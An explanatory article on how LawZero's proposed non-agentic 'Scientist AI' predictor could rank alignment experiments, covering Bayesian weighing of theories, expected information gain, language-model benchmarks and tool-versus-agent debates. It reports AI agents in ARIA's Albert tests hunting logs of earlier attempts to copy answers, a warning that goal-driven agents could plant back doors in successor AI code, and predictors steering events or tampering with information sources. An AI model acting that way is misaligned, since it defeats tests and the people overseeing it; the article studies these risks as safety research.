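# Designing and running alignment experiments with an AI that only predicts

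## What is a non-agentic predictor, and which parts of an experiment does it leave to others?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that answers a question with a probability or an estimate and has no goal about what happens next. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a predictor under the name Scientist AI. The general idea is older, and by 2012 researchers were already writing about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions.

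Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, alter it and observe how it behaves. AI agents, which act on their own toward goals, can do some of this work. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent with bad goals that helps design the next generation of AI could propose code with back doors that its users fail to find. The paper favors taking advice from a system with no stake in the outcome. Such a system only gives advice, so someone else has to carry out the experiment.

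### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code over the internet. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from knowledge.

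Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, and it is the hardest of the three to spot. A chess engine is goal-directed because its makers built it to favour wins over losses. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is not goal-directed if training only pushes it to give high probability to what was observed. If training counts errors on one category double, the classifier has a preference. By the same standard, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no goals. It can gain them through reinforcement learning from human ratings, or from a surrounding program that repeatedly prompts it to predict what a person with a certain goal would write next.

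The 2025 paper claims that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence but restricts both affordances and goals, on the ordinary engineering principle that a safety measure should have a backup. The design limits the system's affordances to outputting probabilities. Each well-posed question has exactly one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system can't choose between correct answers for their effect on the reader. It also carries no memory from one question to the next. This is the ideal, and the paper acknowledges that a trained network only approximates the correct probability. Researchers dispute whether such a network could still develop goals.

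### Theories, weights and forecasts

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Later papers from LawZero use other names and divide the work somewhat differently, but they still have separate components for proposing explanations and assigning probabilities.

The weighing of theories follows Bayes' rule. After the data have come in, each theory T gets a weight proportional to a product:

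weight of T ∝ (prior probability of T) × (probability of the data if T is true)

The prior favours short theories. It halves with every extra bit that a theory needs for its statement, so ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. The resulting set of weights is the posterior: the probabilities given to competing theories after taking the data into account. To answer a question, the inference machine asks what each theory implies and averages the replies by weight:

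P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(answer if T is true) × (posterior probability of T)

This average is the posterior predictive. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one of them implies that a certain action is harmful. The posterior predictive gives weight to both, so it assigns a substantial probability to harm. A neural network trained in the ordinary way can learn either explanation, since both fit, and then give a confident answer that the evidence doesn't justify. Nobody can list all theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average.

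The data also need preparation, because people write things that are false or that serve a purpose, and a system that learns directly from their text learns to repeat them. LawZero's method, contextualization, rewrites most text as a record of who said what. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes the fact that this claim appeared on a certain website on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements count as facts in their own right. In AI research, the measured score from a training run could enter as a fact, while a paper's explanation of why the score went up would enter as something its authors wrote.

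### Training without feedback from the world

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous. If training rewarded it for being right about events that its own answers influence, it could learn to steer those events. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast Brazil's results. The player can easily be right by predicting a loss and then trying to lose on purpose.

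The proposed safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the predictor no feedback about what its answers bring about in the world. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), developers therefore may not reward the predictor for later events, or release several saved versions and keep the one that turned out most accurate. Training must depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of publishing its own answer, because forecasting an effect is different from being rewarded for producing it.

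When someone runs an experiment that a predictor rated highly, the 2026 paper allows developers to add the result to a larger dataset as an ordinary record and train a later version of the predictor on that dataset. They cannot use the result to score the predictor's advice as good or bad.

### A theoretical scientist

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bengio says that "Scientist AI" is "like a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist". It tries to understand the data and does not plan experiments, though he adds, "We can use that later for planning experiments."

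Fornasiere and colleagues make the same distinction more sharply. When two theories agree equally well with every past observation, a human scientist would look for a test that separates them, but the Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to settle the matter by intervening in the world. The 2025 paper seems to give the AI a larger role, since it includes a recipe for generating experiments according to how much they would teach, but it also leaves the experiments themselves to people: "Humans can then perform or simulate the sampled experiments." The two accounts are compatible if people supply the wish to settle the question and use the predictor's probabilities to decide how.

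By late 2026 the Scientist AI was still mostly a design. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried its methods for approximating a posterior over theories only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The 2026 paper offers a formal safety argument for the predictor, but for contextualization it gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale, and on 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. In November the organisation's research page listed papers but no released system. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, an article published that month by the Canadian outlet Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products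 in 2027 and to use them first to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

Anyone who wants to know today how well AI can forecast experiments therefore has to test ordinary language models. The results are only indirect evidence about LawZero's planned predictor, because companies train ordinary models to imitate human text and then to please or assist users. LawZero intends to start its predictor from a randomly initialised network to avoid these tendencies.

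### Two kinds of experiment, and a model that flatters

Alignment researchers learn about models in two main ways. One is the training run, in which they train a new model or further train an existing one, deliberately change the data or the procedure, and see how the result behaves. The other is an intervention inside a finished model, in which they alter its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes, midway through processing a text and see what changes. In one such study, described on LawZero's research page, researchers blanked out the activations at one sentence of a text, or added random noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters located the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy.

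An imaginary case shows how both kinds apply to one question. A company fine-tunes a chat model (trains it further) on a few thousand replies to beginners in an online drawing course. The replies are warm and full of praise. Afterwards the model flatters users on other subjects too, praising weak business plans and agreeing with wrong sums. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

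Under the praise explanation, the behavior spread because the drawing-course replies strengthened a general tendency to please that the model already had. Under the forgetting explanation, further training on any narrow material, with or without praise, would have made the model forget what it had earlier learned about disagreeing with users.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the same replies with the praise edited out. The new copy should not flatter if praise was the cause, but should flatter about as much as the first one did if forgetting was. Researchers could also find the pattern of activations that goes with praise in the drawing course, suppress it in the flattering model, and ask that model about business plans. This second test is less conclusive, because suppressing praise might reduce flattery whatever its cause.

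### Which steps are questions and which are acts

From the first puzzled look at the flattering model to a changed opinion about it, there are eight steps.

| Step | In the flattery case | Question or act? |
|---|---|---|
| State rival explanations | Praise or forgetting | Someone must propose them; their probabilities are a question |
| Propose tests | Fine-tune on replies without praise | Someone must propose them; their likely value is a question |
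| Forecast results | Will the new copy flatter? | Question |
| Choose | This run, before the intervention | Forecasts can supply a ranking; committing the budget is an act |
| Implement | Edit the replies, write the training script | Act |
| Run | Train the new copy | Act |
| Measure | Collect its answers and grade them | Collecting is an act; "does this answer flatter?" is a question |
| Update | Reweigh praise and forgetting | Question, once someone has recorded the result |

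The first two rows involve stating an explanation, which a component that only returns probabilities cannot do, however capable it is. It can estimate how probable the forgetting explanation is once somebody has written it down. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this limit and pair their probability estimator with a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments. They do not hold the generator to the same standard of neutrality, since the estimator checks its output. Without such a generator, researchers can write the list of hypotheses themselves.

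A non-agentic predictor only outputs probabilities, so it cannot implement or run an experiment. Steps such as editing a dataset or starting a training job need an executor, which can be a person, a script or another AI system.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the predictor's posterior gives the praise explanation a weight of 0.6 and forgetting 0.4. The chance that the new copy still flatters is 0.1 if praise was the cause and 0.8 if forgetting was. The posterior predictive probability that it flatters is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the executor trains the copy and it does flatter, the weight on forgetting rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84. If it doesn't, the weight on praise rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. The forecast of 0.38 alone changes neither weight, because it contains no information that the posterior lacked.

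More computation might still change the predictor's probabilities, even without new data. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls the uncertainty that more computing power can reduce "computational uncertainty", and distinguishes it from uncertainty due to missing data. According to the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the exact posterior may assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the outputs of code. A training run is itself a computation, so an ideal predictor given the full training script, the data and every random choice could work out whether the new copy flatters before anyone trained it. A real predictor has to find a shortcut through billions of arithmetic steps, and where no good shortcut exists, training the copy may be the most efficient way to get the answer.

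## How can a predictor work out which experiment would teach the most?

Once researchers have written down rival explanations and some possible tests, a predictor can help them rank the tests by forecasting how likely each result would be under each explanation. A formula called an acquisition rule then uses these forecasts to score each test.

The best-known rule goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley used information theory in 1956 to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge, and later made this part of a general theory of Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) review how the field has developed since in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*. They list successes in psychology, physics and neuroscience, but judge the uptake to have been modest, partly because the calculations take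 so much computation.

### Expected information gain

Lindley's rule needs a measure of uncertainty. Information theory supplies one called entropy, written H and measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can have. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits if one answer has a probability of 0.9, and to 0 if the answer is certain.

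The expected information gain of an experiment is the average amount by which its result should reduce the entropy of the theories:

expected information gain = H(theories now) − average of H(theories once the result is in)

Nobody knows the result yet, so the average covers all possible results, each weighted by its posterior predictive probability. The same number comes out when theories and results change places:

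expected information gain = H(result) − average of H(result if a given theory is true)

This version is usually easier to work with. H(result) is the predictor's total uncertainty about the result. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone revealed the true theory, for example because two runs of the same training script come out differently. The formula subtracts this part because it can't help distinguish between the theories.

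*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also derives the expected information gain from the scoring of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to the theories and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The forecaster gets the best average score by stating honest probabilities. The expected information gain is how much the forecaster can expect the score to improve by seeing the experiment's result before stating probabilities.

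### Three tests of the flattering model

The imaginary chat model began to flatter everyone after training on a drawing course. Suppose the praise and forgetting explanations are now equally likely, and researchers are considering three tests. All the numbers are made up.

Test A is the training run on replies without the praise. The chance that the new copy does not flatter is 0.9 if praise caused the flattery and 0.1 if forgetting did. Test B is the intervention that suppresses the activation pattern for praise. The chance that flattery drops is 0.6 if praise was the cause and 0.5 if forgetting was. Test C checks whether the model opens its next reply with "Hello" or "Hi", and each has a 0.5 chance under both explanations.

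| Test | Chance of success: praise / forgetting | Entropy of the result | Average entropy once the cause is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: train without praise | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.000 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| B: suppress praise inside the model | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.9928 bits | 0.9855 bits | 0.0073 bits |
| C: "Hello" or "Hi" | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits | 0 bits |

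For Test A, the overall chance of success is 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, so the result has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the cause would reduce that to 0.469 bits, a difference of 0.531 bits. The other version of the formula gives the same answer, because either result raises one explanation from 0.5 to 0.9, which reduces the entropy of the explanations from 1 bit to 0.469.

A success in Test B would raise the probability of the praise explanation from 0.5 to only about 0.55, and a failure would lower it to about 0.44. The result of Test C is fully uncertain, but learning it would not change that probability. A rule that ranked tests only by how unpredictable their results are would rank C as high as A.

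The order can change when researchers account for compute. If Test A takes 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and Test B takes one, then A yields 0.0053 bits per GPU-hour and B yields 0.0073. By that measure, researchers should start with B.

Running Test B 100 times would bring about 0.49 bits, slightly less than a single run of Test A for the same money. The total is less than 100 times the first run's gain, which would be 0.73 bits, because there is only 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two explanations is right. Each result removes some of that uncertainty, so later repeats partly confirm what earlier ones already suggested, and the expected gain from the hundredth is less than half that from the first. The 0.49 figure also assumes that the repeats are independent. If they all use one model and one set of questions, they share the same quirks and add less. A per-hour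 ranking is therefore a guide to which test to run next, and researchers need to recompute it after each result.

Expected information gain also counts every bit about the theories equally, whether or not it would affect anybody's decision.

### When the estimate is expensive

The table took only a few lines of arithmetic because there were two explanations and each test had two possible results. When there are a huge number of theories and each result is a long list of numbers, nobody can calculate the gain exactly. A program can estimate it by drawing a theory from the posterior, simulating a result under that theory, and comparing the result's probability under that theory with its average probability over all theories.

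That average takes a lot of computation because the program has to estimate it anew for every simulated result, using a second batch of theories. With 10,000 simulated results and 100 theories in each batch, scoring one candidate experiment takes a million evaluations. Rainforth and colleagues give the best rate at which this basic method's error shrinks as computation grows, which implies that halving the typical error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

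If an experiment has only a few possible results, the program can go through all of them instead of sampling. For larger problems, it can first train a function to approximate the average probability, then reuse it for every simulated result, so that the amounts of computation for the two steps are added instead of multiplied.

Scoring one experiment at a time has another weakness. Suppose the company grades flattery with an automatic grader that may be unreliable. Checking the grader would give no information about praise or forgetting, so its expected information gain about the causes is zero. A rule that looks only one step ahead would therefore never choose the check, even though a checked grader would make the next test much more informative. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods, such as deep adaptive design, that train a network in advance to choose each experiment based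 on the results so far, aiming to maximize the total information gain over the whole series. In published tests, these methods often did better than one-step rules. But the training needs a good simulator of the experiments, which alignment researchers don't have for most questions about large models.

### How the Scientist AI would propose experiments

So far the researchers have supplied the list of tests, but Bengio and colleagues (2025) want the Scientist AI to help write it. There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so they propose training an experiment generator, a network that writes experiment descriptions. They would train it with GFlowNets, a family of methods in which a network learns to produce items with a probability that grows with some score, in this case the information gained about the theories. Because the generator samples in proportion to the score and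 doesn't always return the top item, people would receive a varied set of good experiments.

Computing the true score for each draft would run into the cost described above. The recipe therefore trains another network to estimate it quickly, using simulated data:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator produces a candidate experiment.
2. The program draws a theory relevant to that experiment from the Scientist AI's posterior.
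3. The program draws an outcome from the Scientist AI's forecast, assuming that the theory is correct and that someone performs the experiment.
4. The Scientist AI computes the probabilities in the formula for information gain, and the logarithm of their ratio becomes the target for the estimator network.
5. Once the estimator is good enough, its scores serve to train the generator.

Suppose the program draws the praise explanation in Test A. Under that explanation, the outcome "does not flatter" has a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average, so drawing it gives a target of log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85. The outcome "flatters" has a probability of 0.1, also compared with 0.5 on average, so drawing it gives a target of log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about −2.32. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53, the same gain as before. A single target is a noisy estimate of the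 gain, but a network trained on many of them with a squared-error loss learns their average. It can then score a new experiment in one pass, without drawing any explanations or outcomes.

None of these steps involves running a real experiment. The data for the estimator come from the Scientist AI's own forecasts, so mistakes in the forecasts become mistakes in the estimator, and the generator may learn to produce the experiments that the estimator overrates. Bengio and colleagues add a check by the Scientist AI to keep the generator from proposing dangerous or unethical experiments. They also worry about proposals that would raise the measured gain by tampering with the source of the information. They would not allow experiments to include such tampering, and would have the system reason about a world in which its own computations play no part.

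Whether a generator trained to seek information has a goal is a question of its own.

### Choosing data instead of experiments

Machine learning researchers use the same formula in active learning, where the "experiment" is getting the correct label for one more example and the "theories" are the settings of a model's parameters that fit the labels so far. Rainforth and colleagues describe active learning as a special case of adaptive experimental design. The best-known score for choosing examples, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is the expected information gain about the parameters.

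The company with the flattering model could build a grader this way. It has 50,000 replies from the model and enough money for people to label 500 of them as flattering or not. It trains several versions of the grader on a few labels, then checks how each one judges a reply such as "Your plan is bold." If half of the versions are confident that this is flattery and half that it isn't, a human label will rule out many of them. If every version gives the reply a 50 percent chance of being flattery, it is probably ambiguous, and the company would learn about as little from a label as from Test C.

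The method has handled much bigger datasets than most other uses of experimental design, including images and text, but mainly for sorting things into a modest number of classes. The review also cites an objection to the usual score, which measures information gained about the model's parameters. Someone who trains a grader wants correct grades on future replies and doesn't care about the parameters. Some parameters may hardly affect those grades, so collecting labels to estimate them is a waste. The remedy is to measure information gained about future predictions instead. Anyone who ranks alignment experiments faces a similar choice between learning what causes flattery in one model and learning which future models will flatter, and the same test can score high for one goal and low for the other.

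### Can language models use the formula?

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tests the formula on the game of 20 Questions. One language model is given a secret target, such as an animal or a celebrity, and another tries to identify it by asking the first up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the questioner lists about 15 possible targets, and the program discards any that conflict with earlier answers and weights the rest equally. The questioner then drafts 15 candidate questions. For each question and possible target, the program reads off the probability that the questioner assigns to each answer. It puts these probabilities into the formula and asks the question with the highest expected gain.

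The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed. The figures below show the share of targets identified with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

| How the next question is chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
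| The model picks from the same drafts by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Highest uncertainty about the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full formula, using the model's own reweighing of targets after each answer | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Full formula, using forecasts of answers for each target | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models and all three sets of targets, the full method beat plain prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. The method in the highest-uncertainty row repeats the mistake about Test C. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this mistake with the question of whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is very uncertain, with an entropy of 0.89 bits, but it stays almost as uncertain (0.88 bits) once the celebrity is known. "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the celebrity is known, so the information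 gain is 0.80 bits.

The last two rows matter most for a predictor. Both use the full formula, but one uses the model's estimates of how likely each answer is for a given target, and the other uses its estimates of how likely each target is after a given answer. The two would agree for a perfectly consistent predictor, but GPT-4o did far better with forecasts of answers. By analogy, an ordinary language model may be more useful for forecasting the result of Test A under each explanation than for judging the explanations directly. Bayes' rule can then turn those forecasts into updated probabilities for the explanations.

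The models were poor at generating varied guesses that fitted the answers so far. When the researchers asked one model for 200 independent guesses, most were a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that the target was male. When the researchers didn't discard impossible guesses like these, GPT-4o's success rate with animals fell from 93 to 25 percent.

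The amount of computation was manageable here because the answers were short. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the full method took about two and a half hours for all 100 animals, and plain prompting took 26 minutes. In one game that the researchers examined closely, using ten possible targets gave five candidate questions the same order as using 85. This is encouraging because choosing a test requires only the right order, not the exact gains.

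Still, 20 Questions is easier than choosing an experiment, because the model can already answer questions such as whether Elvis Presley was European. Nobody knows beforehand whether the copy trained without praise will flatter. The game shows only that the formula works well when the forecasts are good.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model in ten simulated environments based on real scientific models of, for example, the growth of dugongs, the spread of a disease, and how people weigh money now against money later. The language model ran up to ten experiments in each environment and then made predictions. Because the researchers had written the simulators, they could compute the expected information gain of every experiment the language model chose and compare it with the best of 100 random experiments.

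Of the six models tested, GPT-4o came closest to the best random choice. The open model Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments but chose less informative experiments, which suggests that a model can forecast well without choosing experiments well. The models picked experiments by their own judgment instead of applying the formula. In a variant, GPT-4o guided its choices with statistical models of the data, but this didn't consistently help because the ones it wrote tended to be too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships. Background knowledge didn't reliably help either. Some of the six models started from a strong assumption about the environment and kept it despite contrary data.

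These models are old by late 2026 standards, so their scores no longer describe what AI can do. But the straight-line failure has little to do with a model's age. If the list of theories contains only straight lines, the predictor can't identify the experiment that would reveal a curve, however carefully it calculates.

### When the true explanation is missing

Expected information gain measures disagreement among the theories on the list. Suppose the praise and forgetting explanations are both wrong, and the flattering model has instead learned to treat every user as a nervous beginner. Fine-tuning a copy on equally warm replies addressed to professional artists could separate this explanation from the other two. Both of those imply that the copy will flatter, the first because the replies are full of praise and the second because the material is just as narrow. If the probability of flattery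 is 0.9 under both, the expected information gain is zero, and the test that would expose the error is ranked last.

Running more of the favored tests doesn't help. Suppose that under the beginner explanation, copies trained without praise flatter about half the time. Each run of Test A then multiplies the odds between praise and forgetting by nine, in favor of one or the other. After any odd number of runs, the posterior probability of one of these two false explanations is at least 90 percent. As that probability approaches certainty, the expected gain from any further test approaches zero, even though there is more to learn.

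Rainforth and colleagues call this problem misspecification, and they consider experimental design especially sensitive to it because the faulty model also determines which data are collected. In the worst cases, the method selects nearly the same experiment again and again. In their example of fitting a straight line, the formula always selects measurements at the two ends of the range, because these fix the slope best. If the true relationship is curved, the measurements in the middle that would reveal the curve are never taken.

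A predictor can notice that something is wrong by checking its forecasts against the results. Suppose ten copies are trained without praise, and five flatter while five don't. If praise caused the flattery, the chance of five or more flattering copies would be about 1 in 600. If forgetting caused it, the chance of five or fewer would be equally low. The result's low probability under both explanations signals a problem, but Bayes' rule misses it because it only compares the explanations with each other and gives even odds.

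*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system built around this check. The system keeps a list of candidate models of some process and weights them by how well they explain the data. It picks the next experiment using a measure of how much the models' forecasts differ, which approximates the expected information gain. When the best model predicts badly, a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests) suggests new candidates, often small changes to old ones. The language model is used only for these suggestions, while conventional statistical methods handle the weights, the forecasts and the choice of experiment.

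In one set of tests, the system had to find the law that sets the speed of a simulated chemical reaction by choosing values for seven inputs, such as temperature, acidity and inhibitor concentration. It began with three measurements and nine textbook mechanisms, plus up to a dozen suggestions from the language model, and then chose 22 more measurements. In one reaction that Murphy follows step by step, poor predictions led the system to ask for new candidates after 6 measurements and again after 15. The second request produced a law that sharply reduced the error.

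Murphy reports that the system reached a given accuracy with substantially fewer experiments than the systems it was compared with, including a language model that forecast results directly from the data. For a law that combined an inhibitor with the effect of temperature, its error after 15 measurements was 0.033, against 0.750 for an earlier system that combined a language model with automated equation fitting. It did worse than the earlier system on a reaction that followed a simple power law, where it produced a formula of the wrong shape and had an error of 0.115, against 0.018.

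The system also did well on 30 virtual diabetes patients. For each patient, it was given two combinations of meals and insulin doses and could choose only four more. On simulated nerve cells, where the random behavior of ion channels affects every measurement, the results depended heavily on whether the candidate models included that randomness. In one example, models that included it had an error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for models that didn't.

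Most of these comparisons are between whole systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from choosing good experiments and how much from fitting good models, though Murphy reports some evidence that the chosen chemistry experiments beat random ones. The chemistry comparison covers only 115 of 171 runs, because it leaves out those in which the earlier system couldn't be scored at every stage. Murphy judges success by the accuracy of predictions for new experiments, because different mechanisms can give the same predictions. That may not be enough for alignment, because a researcher who wants to remove the cause of flattery needs to know which of two equally accurate explanations is true, at least if they imply different remedies.

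The division of labor still fits the Scientist AI, because that design also separates proposing theories from weighing them. But it depends on someone or something eventually proposing the right theory. Otherwise, the check can only keep showing that every theory on the list predicts badly.

### Finding the cause and finding the best score

Many automated research systems look for the best result rather than an explanation. The company might try 200 fine-tuning recipes and keep whichever produces the least flattery. A common method is Bayesian optimization, which uses forecasts to decide which recipe to try next. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this method also fits Lindley's framework if the unknown is which recipe is best instead of which theory is true.

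Explaining flattery and minimizing it call for different experiments. Doubling the praise in the drawing course would help to show whether praise causes flattery, but it would probably make the model more flattering, so it wouldn't help a search for the least flattering model. That search may include dozens of runs that make small improvements to a good recipe, all of which both explanations predict equally well. A system's success at optimization is therefore weak evidence that it can find out why something happens.

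The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tested both abilities with one system. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a set of language-model agents. A "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" chooses which to pursue, and a "Technician" carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan. The Director judges which hypothesis would be most useful to test, and no part of Albert computes expected information gain.

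For the discovery task, the researchers put Albert into five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and gave it three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found two. In a world built around cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three. These are the best of three attempts, and the scoring didn't penalize false rules, so Albert could have reported some alongside the real ones. Even so, scores had risen considerably over the previous six months of model releases.

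In the optimization task, Albert mixed 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Measurements were noisy, and experiments after the first 15 reduced the score. The researchers ran four versions of Albert 50 times each, with and without the ability to write code and to remember strategies from earlier attempts. Overall, these abilities helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, whereas GPT-5.4 used about 35 and found somewhat worse ones. Some runs failed because the model wrote a search program too large for its computer.

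In Rowstron and Chadha's early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to take the answers from them, so the researchers had to block access to those logs. An old log is very informative to an agent that only has to find the rules, and a measure of information gain doesn't distinguish between reading the answer and doing the experiment.

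## Does choosing experiments make the predictor an agent?

A system that ranks experiments by expected information gain looks goal-directed. In the flattery example, it ranks Test A (the training run without praise) above Test C (the greeting check) because Test A would reveal more about the cause. This ranking seems to express a preference between outcomes, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by goal-directedness.

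The argument gets stronger if the system looks several tests ahead. It may then check the automatic grader first so that the next test is more useful, which is planning. A longer plan might include getting more GPUs, since more computing power helps answer almost any question.

Parts of the 2025 Scientist AI paper support this argument. Bengio and colleagues write that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next query, something they want to avoid. A series of experiments comes close to this, because each result changes the forecasts used to choose the next experiment. A proposal for an experiment is also a short action plan, and they accept that asking the system for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even without a reward function.

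On the other hand, the predictor in the flattery example supplied only probabilities. A separate formula did the ranking, so the preference was in a line of code that anyone could read. Keeping the preference outside the predictor has a downside, though, and critics doubt that it removes the danger.

### Do systems that choose their own data do better?

The idea of having an AI calculate the best action without carrying it out goes back at least to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what became known as tool AI. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to its user, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

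In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is speed. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest of the program can at most double its speed. The same limit applies to a lab where a researcher takes a day to approve each one-day training run.

The other reason is that the skills for choosing actions also help a system choose what to learn from. Gwern cites a result from active learning theory that, on a toy problem, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε randomly chosen examples but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Suppose copies of the chat model start to flatter once the share of praise in their training data passes some threshold, and researchers want to locate that threshold to within 0.1 percentage points. Testing random shares would take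 roughly 1,000 training runs. Always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only 10, because each run halves the range.

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. It can match the tool by not acting, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

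This is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but the halving strategy takes a few lines of code and has a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does. Gwern's example of AlphaGo is different because that program, after learning to predict the moves of human Go players, became superhuman by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. A lab can get the improvement that comes from choosing data well without rewarding a system for winning. Much of what language models can do also comes from predicting a huge fixed body of text that the model didn't choose.

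Some critics of the Scientist AI go further than Gwern and argue that a system can't learn causes without acting, because a correlation, such as one between praise and flattery, can have several causal explanations. They are right when the data is purely observational and no further assumptions are made. But although the predictor needs data from interventions, it doesn't have to carry them out itself. Its dataset can include experiments that other people ran, and someone else will run the new ones too.

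If a non-agentic system needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, developers may build a larger system, which could make unintended goals more likely to develop. Nobody has worked out whether the net effect is more agency or less.

### Where unlimited curiosity leads

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two kinds of agent whose only goal is knowledge, both based on work by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict. The information-seeking agent maximizes the information it expects to gain about which world it is in. In a world with randomness, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. Ranking Test C as high as Test A is the same mistake.

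In deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate, both agents eventually come as close as possible to the best strategy for their goal. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), part of their advantage is that they never have to choose between exploring and using what they already know, so they can explore all the time. In both works, the agents plan only up to a finite horizon.

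A goal of maximizing information gain includes no penalty for harm. Releasing both copies of the chat model to a million users would teach researchers a lot about praise and forgetting, and the formula for information gain would subtract nothing if users lost their savings on business plans that the model praised.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents with a very strong guarantee: in any world with computable probabilities, the agent's prospects eventually approach the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. These agents seek reward, although some explore in the same way as Orseau's information seeker. They prove that, for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either bring the event about or lose all real opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the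 agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated.

To prove this, suppose the agent tries some action only a finite number of times. In some possible world that matches everything it has seen, one more try would bring the highest reward forever. An agent whose guarantee covers every possible world can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying every action. If one of those actions has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, it will eventually do so.

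The theorem assumes unlimited time and a true world with no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker conclusion for agents that only approach the best performance on average. The three best-known designs with such performance guarantees try everything even if the world does contain a heaven.

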